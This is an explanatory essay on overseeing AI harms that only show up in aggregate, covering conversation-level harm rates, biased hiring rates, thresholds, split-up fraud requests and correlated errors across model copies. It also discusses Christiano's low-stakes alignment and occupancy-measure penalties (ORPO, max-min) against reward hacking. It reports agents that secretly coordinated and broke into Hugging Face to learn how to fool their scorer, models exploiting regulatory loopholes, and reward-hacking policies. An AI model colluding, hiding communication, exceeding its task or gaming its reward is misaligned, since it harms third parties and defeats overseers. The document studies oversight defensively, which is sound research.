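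A reader who opened one of the severe conversations could probably recognize the harm, but learning how often it occurs, where, and whether the rate is rising or falling requires aggregate data. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of the harm, compared with under 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with such potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not establish why. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so immediate approval is a poor way to find them.

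A rate as low as 0.076% is sensitive to small classification errors, so it is better evidence of rough scale than of an exact number. The stronger model's ratings fell within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but if it wrongly rated even one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for most of the measured rate.

Harm can build over the course of a single conversation. In one group of severe cases, the chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, as the story grew more elaborate. Sharma and colleagues also expect the effects to compound across conversations, when people act on distorted beliefs and end up in situations those beliefs created. They could not measure this because privacy rules limited them to one conversation at a time. If the effects do compound, the harm to a person is greater than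 the sum of the harms in separate conversations, and per-conversation rates don't capture all of it.

### Unequal treatment that appears only in rates

Suppose a hiring assistant decides which applicants get an interview. It can always find a reason to reject a borderline applicant, such as a short stay in a previous job or a vague cover letter, and a manager who reviews the rejection will find it defensible. Now suppose 5,000 equally qualified borderline applicants from each of two groups apply, and the assistant invites 52% of one group and 48% of the other. The standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so a four-point gap is strong evidence of unequal treatment. At the first group's rate, about 200 more people in the second group would have been interviewed, but nobody can tell which ones.

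The harm a rejection does depends on how the assistant treats everyone else, so the total harm can't be found by assessing each rejection separately and adding up the results. If the assistant invited 48% of both groups, the same rejections in the second group would involve no unequal treatment.

An overseer can sometimes measure the harm in each decision, and so add it up across decisions, by changing only the applicant's group, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality on loan applications. The harm in one decision is then the resulting change in the probability of an interview. This check fails if the assistant relies on a trait that correlates with the group, such as a career break, because changing the group leaves the career break in place.

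Stewart's main example is a hiring process with three stages and a rule that a protected group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the majority's. Each stage meets the rule at exactly 80%, but over the whole process the ratio is $0.8^3$, or about 51%. Each stage's rate is already an aggregate over many applicants, so the example is about combining aggregate judgments, not judging single decisions. It is also another case where recording only pass or fail loses the information needed to detect the harm. An auditor who recorded 0.8 for each stage could multiply the three and find the violation.

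### Thresholds

A careful file assistant might save a spare copy of each spreadsheet before editing it. If the 5,000th copy fills the backup server and makes the nightly backup fail, the first 4,999 do no harm and all the harm comes with the next one. The total therefore can't be calculated by assigning a fixed amount of harm to each copy.

If the overseer can see how much space remains, it can tie the harm to a single state-action pair, which is saving a copy when there is room for only one more acceptable file. Per-action oversight can then prevent the failure. But an overseer who objects only to the last copy leaves the server one mistake away from failing. It's better to object earlier, which requires forecasting how many more copies are to come.

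Moral philosophers have studied the same structure. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) describes a fishing village where any one person can take an extra fish without affecting the lake's stock, but the stock collapses if several dozen people do so. Kagan calls this a triggering case, because one extra fish triggers the collapse and most of the others make no difference. If nobody knows which of $n$ acts will be the trigger, each has a $1/n$ chance of causing the whole harm $B$, so its expected harm is $B/n$. In another of his examples, a butcher orders 25 more chickens after every 25 sales. A shopper who buys one chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25, so each purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders on average.

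Kagan's calculation makes a threshold harm additive in expectation, so an overseer could assign each spare copy an expected harm of $B/n$. This figure is right only while the overseer doesn't know how close the current state is to the threshold. With 4,000 free places and a cleanup due tonight, the expected harm of another copy is close to zero, and with one place left it is close to $B$.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

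Many actions can combine to cause serious harm even when no single one has a noticeable effect. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. In one version, each torturer gives one victim severe pain by turning up an electric current a thousand times. In the other, each torturer turns up the current for every victim by a single step, too small for anyone to feel. The victims suffer just as much in the second version, but none of the "harmless torturers", as Parfit called them, has made any victim perceptibly worse off.

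Parfit's answer, quoted in the New Statesman (2025), is that "we must appeal to what the torturers together do." On this view, an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. In the same article, the philosopher Jeff McMahan questions whether someone who causes one victim excruciating pain is doing nothing worse than someone who adds an undetectable amount of pain to each of a thousand victims.

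Kagan reviews several other replies:

- Each torturer bears an equal share of the total harm. This gives bad results elsewhere. If four people are enough to save 25 lives and a fifth joins in, the fifth gets credit for five lives while doing nothing useful, and could use that credit to justify leaving someone else to die.
- Harms too small to perceive are still harms. Kagan finds this plausible for some kinds of harm but not for pain, since a pain that feels no worse doesn't seem to be worse.
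- Some step must be a trigger after all, so the expected-cost argument applies. This is Kagan's own view. The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied that he had not shown that a trigger must exist. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, accepts that Kagan's argument has serious gaps but defends his conclusion, on the grounds that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case.

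In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) answers the torturers' excuse without having to settle what victims can feel. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a machine has levels from 0 to 1,000 and no single step up makes the victim worse off. One lottery sets the machine at a random level from 0 to 999. Another uses the same draw and adds one level. Whatever the draw, the second lottery leaves the victim no worse off, so it should be permissible to choose and no worse for the victim. But both lotteries offer the same chances of levels 1 to 999, and the second replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of the worst level, which is plainly worse. The torturers' excuse fails because it relies both on the claim that no step makes the victim worse off and on the principle that an act guaranteed to leave someone no worse off is permissible.

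Unlike the philosophers, an overseer of AI agents can try to prevent the harm without settling who deserves blame for it. If pain rises evenly with the current, each turn of the torturers' dial adds harm too small to detect on its own, so the overseer should measure the effect of many turns together. If the pain comes in jumps, the overseer should watch the level of the current.

### A harmful task in innocent parts

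Suppose someone asks the file assistant for the names of the people who can approve large payments. In another conversation they ask for a summary of how the finance director writes, and in a third for a payment request in that style. Each request is ordinary office work, but together they prepare a fraud. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ equal 1 if the assistant completes the corresponding part and 0 otherwise. If all three parts are necessary, the harm is $B\,x_1x_2x_3$, where $B$ is the harm from the fraud. Any one part alone does no harm, so adding up the harm of each part separately would give a total of zero. An overseer who sees all three requests can recognize the fraud, but one who sees each conversation separately has little evidence of it.

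Approval records can obscure this kind of harm even when nobody intends it. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that users authorize tasks, software grants permission for single operations, and the consequences follow from the whole sequence. A log could contain 47 approvals without showing where they lead. The argument is sound, but the essay's main examples don't illustrate it well. A coding agent deleted 1,206 records from a database in one, and a coding tool deleted and rebuilt a live system in another. Someone who reviewed either deletion before it ran would have had good reason to stop it.

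A plan can also satisfy every one of a set of sensible rules while defeating their purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a language model in simulated institutions, including 32 that used real regulations from before lawmakers closed a known loophole. They rewarded plans for their measured outcome and never told the model to look for loopholes. Its plans covered 61% of the known loopholes. Without this training, the same model covered 54% with the same number of sampled plans, so training added only 7 percentage points. These were written plans in a simulation, and a person who read a whole plan might well have seen what was wrong with it, but a checker who compared it with one rule at a time would not.

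### The same error in many copies

Companies run many copies of the same model, and copies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same assistant to manage their cash, and each copy has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding today that a certain bank is unsafe and withdrawing its company's deposits. The bank can pay out 50 customers in a day. The errors might be independent, or they might all come from one misleading news story that every copy reads the same way.

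| | Independent errors | One shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistaken withdrawals | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 100 |
| Chance of more than 50 withdrawals | practically zero | 1% |

The second column is far worse, even though the expected number of mistakes is the same in both, because the harm from a bank run is not additive. An auditor who estimated the error rate from decisions on many different days would find 1% in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the auditor would have to compare what the copies did at the same time.

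### Many agents acting together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of an oversight. They wanted to fool the program that scored their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

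The agents divided the labor. METR examined 30 of their runs at random and found that in nine, the agent had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents ran experiments that risked or ruined their own tasks but gave the others useful information. Such an experiment could look like a mistake to someone reading that transcript alone, because its purpose is clear only from the messages between agents. METR concluded that the group reached several milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. It also cautioned that it was hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents did not find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

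The missed warnings fit the same pattern. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what the communication between agents meant. Hundreds of agents answering a note make up an organization, even though one agent leaving a note is only a minor oddity.

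Nonetheless, the incident is a weaker argument for aggregate judgment than its scale suggests. The actions involved in breaking into another company's systems are wrong even when judged individually, and agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI offers customers a tool that has a second model review risky actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it found that this tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. The company also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both estimates may be optimistic, because OpenAI made them with hindsight and expanded the monitoring in response to the incident. Still, per-action oversight could probably have stopped the attack if OpenAI had been using it. It could not have revealed how much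 the agents could do together, or how quickly a new agent would join the group after finding it. To learn that, METR needed the message archive and about 1,300 transcripts, and it relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read them.

### Christiano's low-stakes alignment

In 2021, Paul Christiano described a setting in which judging single decisions may be enough even though only large numbers of decisions matter. He calls a situation *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care instead about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the system starts to behave badly, retraining corrects it before the damage becomes serious.

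His argument turns total harm into a sum. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the system makes decision $y$ at step $t$ and an aligned system, one that does what people want, makes every later decision. Let $y_t$ be the system's actual decision and $y_t^*$ the aligned one. Since $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes aligned behavior from the next step on, it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. Neighboring terms then cancel, and the total loss over $T$ decisions is

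$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\big].$$

Each term belongs to one decision, so developers can score a random sample of decisions by this difference and train on the scores. MONA's proof that an agent can outperform an expert uses the same method, in which an action's value is the return expected if the expert takes over afterward.

Let $\rho$ be the most any one decision can matter, and let $k$ be the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the latest data. Christiano's goal is a total loss of at most about $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ decisions. The average loss per decision is then at most about $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks as the system keeps running. If $k = 1{,}000$ and we ignore constants, this limit is a tenth of $\rho$ after 100 million decisions and a hundredth after 10 billion. Mathematicians have proved bounds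 of this type for simple (convex) learning problems. Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions of those proofs, so Christiano relies on a judgment that they will behave similarly.

Christiano doesn't regard low-stakes settings as safe. Even if safeguards made every large change slow, the world could still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people didn't understand. The sum shows that the harm divides among decisions, but someone still has to estimate $U_t$, which he concedes nobody can compute exactly.

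Correlated errors are a serious objection. A voting scheme can absorb a small share of random mistakes, but a flawed model is more likely to make many related mistakes at once. Christiano's sum doesn't require errors to be independent, so the algebra still holds, but correlated errors cast doubt on the condition that $\rho k$ is small. If a thousand assistants each make one decision a minute and are retrained daily, $k$ is 1.44 million. In the bank example, all the withdrawals happen before anyone can retrain the assistants, and the withdrawal that exhausts the bank's cash causes much of the harm by itself. The situation therefore isn't low-stakes, even though each withdrawal looks like a small decision.

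Another objection is that a policy's value may not be an average of scores for separate decisions. Suppose two copies of the file assistant must file a customer's papers independently, either by name or by number. Either system is fine as long as both copies use the same one. If each copy files by name with probability $q$, the chance that they match is

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

This is 1 when $q$ is 0 or 1, and one half when $q$ is one half. If filing by name and filing by number each get a fixed score, the average score changes linearly with $q$, so its value at one half is midway between its values at 0 and 1. It can't be lower than both, as the true value is. Sampling more decisions doesn't help, because the scores themselves are wrong.

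For such cases, Christiano proposes that the overseer adjust each decision's score to what the system currently does elsewhere. If the copies file by name 60% of the time, the overseer rewards filing by name, and training moves both copies toward it. The method can stall when success requires three things to go right and the system currently gets none of them right. Improving one then has no effect on the result, so an overseer who scores only immediate improvement has nothing to reward. Where the method works, developers can train on single decisions, but the overseer must first know the 60% figure, which can't be learned from any single filing decision.

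## Keeping an agent's states close to those of a trusted policy

With occupancy-measure regularization, a company can train a new file assistant on a rough score minus a penalty for time spent in situations that a trusted older assistant seldom reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues developed the method as a defense against reward hacking and proved that it protects the true reward under certain conditions.

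The starting point is a simple inequality. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, then for any policy $\pi$ and reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$,

$$|J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)| \le \sum_{s,a} |\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)|.$$

The true reward is one such $R$, so by the inequality, a new policy with nearly the same occupancy measure as the trusted one can't be much worse or much better. To improve on the old assistant, designers have to get some information from the proxy reward about which changes are good.

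### Correlated proxies

Suppose the company scores the assistant by the requests it closes. When the old assistant closes a request, it has usually done something useful, so the score is informative about the old assistant's work. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy $\tilde R$ *r-correlated* with the true reward $R$ if the two have correlation $r > 0$ over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits:

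$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right].$$

Here $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards over those pairs, and $r$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each pair weighted by how often the reference policy visits it. Rewards on pairs that the reference policy never visits do not affect $r$. For example, if the old assistant never closed requests without reading them, the rewards for doing so have no effect on $r$, even though a new assistant might do it.

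In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, the true goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But an agent trained on average speed permanently stops a car on the on-ramp so that highway traffic never slows down for merging cars, and the drivers stuck behind that car never arrive.

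The definition compares an agent with the reference policy. An agent that games its score in one part of the job but does better overall than the reference policy isn't reward hacking in this sense. If the reference policy performs poorly, an agent can also perform poorly without counting as reward hacking.

A proxy learned from data can meet the definition fairly easily. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if its mean squared error over the reference policy's state-action pairs is at most $\varepsilon$ times the true reward's variance, then $r$ is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

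### What Theorem 5.1 guarantees

Their main result, Theorem 5.1, applies to any policy $\pi$ that meets a coverage condition. Let $G$ be the policy's improvement over the reference policy in true reward, in units of $\sigma_R$, and let $\tilde G$ be its improvement in proxy reward, in units of $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Then

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}}{r}.$$

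Designers want to know $G$ and can't measure it, but they can measure $\tilde G$. The term subtracted from $\tilde G$ is a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

It is zero when the occupancy measures match, and grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the reference policy rarely goes. The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is zero for a perfect proxy and approaches 1 as the proxy becomes uninformative.

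For example, take $r = 0.8$, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2} = 0.6$. If the proxy reward rises by 0.4 standard deviations at a divergence of 0.25, the true reward has risen by at least $(0.4 - 0.6\times 0.5)/0.8 = 0.125$ standard deviations. If the same gain requires a divergence of 1, the bound is $(0.4-0.6)/0.8 = -0.25$, and the true reward may have fallen.

To prove the theorem, let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The difference $\tilde Z - rZ$ then has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under that policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity changes between the reference distribution and another by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times the quantity's standard deviation under the reference. The average of $\tilde Z - rZ$ under the new policy is therefore at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging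 gives the theorem.

Applying the same inequality to $\tilde Z$ alone shows that the proxy reward can't rise by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. The bound is therefore above zero only if the policy achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the largest proxy gain possible at its divergence. For $r = 0.8$ that fraction is 60%, which seems attainable. For $r = 0.3$ it is 95%, so the bound will rarely show that a policy is an improvement when the proxy is weak.

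Dropping the constants leaves an objective for training:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

Keeping the reference policy brings no gain and no penalty, so its bound is zero. Any policy that maximizes the objective therefore has a bound of at least zero, which rules out reward hacking but does not guarantee improvement. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy gets the bound above zero. They also construct one where maximizing the bound produces the best possible policy.

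The coverage condition is that the new policy never visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. The correlation contains no information about such pairs, and a single one makes the divergence infinite. For example, if the old assistant always used the same backup tool, the theorem can't support switching to a better one, even if everybody at the company would approve. Designers could widen the old assistant's coverage by adding some randomness to its choices, but using a tool that it tries only once in a million steps will still carry a very large penalty.

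### When a penalty on actions fails

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually penalize differences in actions instead. In each state they compute the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$, and average it over the states the new policy visits. This is much easier to calculate, since it needs only the two policies' probabilities.

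Laidlaw and colleagues show how keeping an agent's actions close to those of a trusted policy can go wrong, using an agent that doses insulin for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, and the proxy prioritizes the cost of insulin. One policy gives doses very close to those of the reference policy, but tends to give slightly less. The shortfall accumulates and moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, so the distribution of glucose levels changes drastically even though the distribution of doses barely changes.

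Their Theorem A.5 generalizes the example. For any $r$ between 0 and 1 and almost any penalty on the average action divergence, there is an environment with an $r$-correlated proxy where some policy raises the penalized score and lowers the true reward. The environment resembles that of the slipping agent. From a good state, the reference policy moves to a bad one with probability $1-g$ at each step and can't return. The new policy moves with twice that probability, and the proxy prefers the bad state. (Two more states, where the rewards agree, supply the correlation.) The figures for $r = 0.5$ are:

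| | Discount 0.99 | Discount 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving at each step, reference policy | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of moving at each step, new policy | 2% | 0.2% |
| Fall in true return, in standard deviations | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Average action KL | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
| Summed action KL | 0.03 | 0.03 |

As runs get longer, the damage stays the same but the average penalty shrinks toward zero, whatever weight designers fix in advance.

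The last row shows that this failure comes from averaging. Let $K$ be the discounted sum of the action divergences,

$$K = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} g^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s_t))\big],$$

so that the average is $(1-g)K$. Under either policy, the probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and of transition probabilities that belong to the environment. The environment's part cancels when one takes the ratio, so the KL divergence between the two distributions of whole trajectories is the sum of the expected action divergences. If discounting represents a chance $1-g$ that the run ends at each step, that sum is $K$, and the occupancy measure is the distribution of the final state-action pair. Discarding the rest of the trajectory can only reduce a KL divergence, which gives

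$$D_{\text{KL}}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}}) \le K.$$

(The two sides are equal when each state contains the whole history, as in the text-generation case that Laidlaw and colleagues analyze.) A small $K$ therefore guarantees similar occupancy measures. For the slipping agent, the average action divergence is only 0.014, but $K$ is 1.4 and the occupancy divergence is about 1.0.

The proof of Theorem 5.1 can be adapted to $K$. If $\tilde Z - rZ$ always stays within an interval of width $w$, then by Pinsker's inequality $w\sqrt{K/2}$ can replace the penalty in the theorem. This doesn't contradict Theorem A.5, which fixes the penalty on the average before choosing the run length. So action penalties can come with a guarantee if designers add up the divergence over the whole run and scale it to the range of the rewards.

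The better argument against summed action penalties is that they are too strict, because they count even harmless differences in the agent's choices. If the new assistant names its temporary files differently, and this adds 0.01 to the divergence at each step, $K$ reaches 1 for runs that average a hundred steps and 10 for runs that average a thousand. Yet if the assistant deletes those files immediately, the company's records could look the same throughout. A penalty on the states visited would leave the assistant more room to improve.

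### KL against chi-squared

Designers can choose the divergence independently of whether it compares actions or occupancy. KL grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' frequencies, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. Suppose a new assistant spends 1% of its time in states where the customer register is corrupt, and the reference policy spends 0.01% of its time there. The KL divergence is then 0.036 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.98. If the reference policy spends only 0.001% of its time there, KL rises to 0.059 and chi-squared to 9.98. Under a KL penalty, an exploit with a high enough reward can therefore remain worthwhile however rarely the reference policy visits the states involved.

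Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on a small chatbot that writes one response per run, so action and occupancy penalties coincide. A small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The original chatbot scored 16.37 on the true reward, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. With the best penalty weights, the median over five random seeds was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for chi-squared. The difference is small, but the chi-squared runs were more consistent. When the language model GPT-4o mini compared the trained chatbots with the original, those trained with chi-squared won 52% to 54% of comparisons in every run, while one KL run won only 12%. The true reward here is itself a model, and the team found that enough training could exploit it too.

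### How ORPO trains a policy

Nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly in a realistic environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between two of them with an algorithm they call Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), which repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and collect the same number of trajectories from each.
2. Train a small neural network, the discriminator, to tell which policy a state-action pair came from. For a perfect discriminator, the output is $d(s,a) = \log\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$. This is 0 for a pair that both policies visit equally often and about 2.3 for one that the current policy visits ten times as often.
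3. Average $e^{d}-1$ over the current policy's pairs to get an estimate $\widehat{\chi^2}$ of the divergence.
4. Replace the proxy reward at each step with
$$R'(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\widehat{\chi^2}}}\big(e^{d(s,a)}-1\big).$$
5. Update the policy on the adjusted rewards with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and start again, because the ratio has now changed.

ORPO converts an aggregate judgment into a number for each action. Unlike MONA, it lets later rewards count toward earlier actions. The insulin agent loses reward at every step when the patient's glucose is unusual, and training attributes some of that loss to the low doses that caused it.

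To keep training stable, the team had to discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the divergence and cap the penalty for any one step. Without a cap, training broke down with numerical errors. Because of the cap, ORPO doesn't enforce the coverage condition, since the penalty for entering a state that the reference policy never visits is finite.

### Results in simulation

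Besides the chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues used four simulated environments. The reference policies for the traffic and insulin agents described above imitate a standard model of human driving and an established insulin controller, respectively. In the pandemic environment, an agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out political downsides. The reference policy imitates strategies that real governments used or researchers wrote by hand. In the tomato environment, a robot waters plants but can also stand in a sprinkler, from which every plant appears watered.

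The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five seeds with chi-squared penalties, each at the weight that worked best.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
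| Penalty on state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| Penalty on state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The glucose result is the strongest. Training on the proxy alone made the outcome about eight times worse than the reference policy's, while the state-action penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward. Weak action penalties allowed hacking, and even strong ones never beat the reference policy. The team tried KL weights from 0.00003 to 0.6, a range wide enough to make up for the difference between an average and a sum at the discount they used, so averaging can't be the whole explanation here.

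The other columns are less favorable. In traffic, the action penalty did almost as well as the state-action penalty, and the penalty on states alone did much worse than either. Theorem 5.1 covers state-only penalties only where the rewards don't depend on the action, which may not be true of traffic. In the pandemic task, every method scored far below training on the true reward. The best, a KL penalty on states, scored −10.24 and closed about a fifth of the gap. The tomato column somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the team created the reference policy by training on the true reward, which real designers don't have, and then making a tenth of its actions random.

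They also can't use it to choose the penalty weight, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, and the choice makes a large difference. In the glucose task, a state-action weight of 0.01 gave the good result, while weights of 0.0025 and 0.05 gave −93.3 and −113.3, both worse than the reference policy. The result at 0.05 is surprising because the team's figure for $\sigma_{\tilde R}$, the largest weight the theorem can require, is also 0.05. A policy that exactly maximized the penalized objective at that weight couldn't have a lower discounted true return than the reference policy. The shortfall must come from something the theorem doesn't account for, such as an inaccurate discriminator or incomplete training.

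An early version of their work also covered the case where designers have no trusted policy but have an example of a policy that hacks. Rewarding distance from the hacking policy prevented hacking in their experiments. The rationale is weaker, though, because a policy can be far from one exploit and close to another.

### Optimizing against the worst correlated reward

ORPO trains on one proxy with a penalty. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start instead from every reward that could be the true one. Let $\mathcal{R}_r$ be the set of all rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy under the reference policy, with a fixed mean and variance. Their objective is

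$$\max_\pi \min_{R\in\mathcal{R}_r} J(\pi,R).$$

The minimum has an exact formula. Let $P$ be the proxy, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Any reward in the set, scaled in the same way, equals $rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Q$ for some $Q$ that is uncorrelated with $P$. The worst $Q$ is lowest where the new policy has increased its visits most, after allowing for the part of the change that $P$ accounts for. The worst-case improvement over the reference policy is then

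$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2}.$$

In the earlier example, with $r = 0.8$, a proxy gain of 0.4 and a divergence of 0.25, this comes to $0.32 - 0.6\times 0.3 = 0.14$, slightly above the 0.125 from Theorem 5.1. For policies that raise the proxy reward, both expressions are positive under the same condition, $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P] > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. The max-min method therefore can't establish improvement for any policy that Theorem 5.1 doesn't already cover, but it may select a different policy because it computes the worst case exactly.

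Liu and colleagues also found a practical fault in ORPO. Its discriminator received too few updates in each round, so its estimates for unfamiliar state-action pairs were too low, and the policy kept visiting some pairs that the reference policy never reached. They therefore compared their method with both the original ORPO and a version with a thoroughly trained discriminator. Worst-case rewards in the table are in standard deviations under the reference policy and exclude pairs that it never visits.

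| | Reference policy | ORPO | ORPO, better discriminator | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, traffic | 0 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Worst case, pandemic | 0 | −5.3 million | −4.5 million | −63 |
| Worst case, glucose | 0 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| True reward, traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 |
| True reward, pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 |
| True reward, glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 |
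| True reward, tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 |

The max-min method trains for worst-case performance and does far better on it than ORPO. But even the max-min policies score below the reference policy they were meant to improve, which scores exactly 0 on this measure. None of the policies in the table has a positive guarantee. Most of them did improve the true reward, so these experiments support occupancy penalties as a useful practical method more than they support the guarantee.

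Designers can get a positive guarantee if they know more about the true reward. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and distance between cars. Its worst case over such rewards was 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. When the team instead used the true reward's features, some of which were missing from training, these figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

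On the true reward, ORPO beat the max-min method in traffic, tomatoes and the chatbot task. This comparison favors ORPO, because its weight was chosen for the best true reward, while Liu and colleagues chose $r$ by worst-case return. In the pandemic task, ORPO did worse than the reference policy, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw's definition, although it had improved on the reference in the original experiments. Liu and colleagues also sampled 1,000 possible rewards at each level of correlation, a fairer test than using only the worst one. The max-min policies had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in traffic and the pandemic task.

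Their method is also sensitive to $r$. Of nine values between 0.1 and 0.9, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a traffic policy better than the reference. The tomato results raise a further doubt about implementation, because ORPO scored below 1 in their runs with weights from 0.021 to 0.05, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues reported about 8.6 at a weight of 0.025 and about 8.0 at 0.05.

Designers could estimate $r$ if people can judge the true reward for a sample of the old assistant's work. With 100 independent judgments and an observed correlation of 0.6, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.71. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end to be cautious. This takes much less effort than specifying the true reward everywhere, but it still requires people who can recognize good work.

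### When no penalty weight selects the best policy

A penalty that prevents hacking can also prevent the improvement designers want. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this conflict in four small gridworlds. They took three policies from each: a safe one that had stopped learning early, one that hacked after training on the flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. They checked whether the policy trained on the true reward would rank above the other two under any penalty weight $\lambda > 0$.

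Let $J_S$, $J_H$ and $J_T$ be the proxy returns of the safe, hacking and true-reward policies, and let $D_H$ and $D_T$ be the occupancy divergences of the hacking and true-reward policies from the safe one. When the hacking policy is farther away, the weight has to satisfy

$$\frac{J_H - J_T}{D_H - D_T} < \lambda < \frac{J_T - J_S}{D_T}.$$

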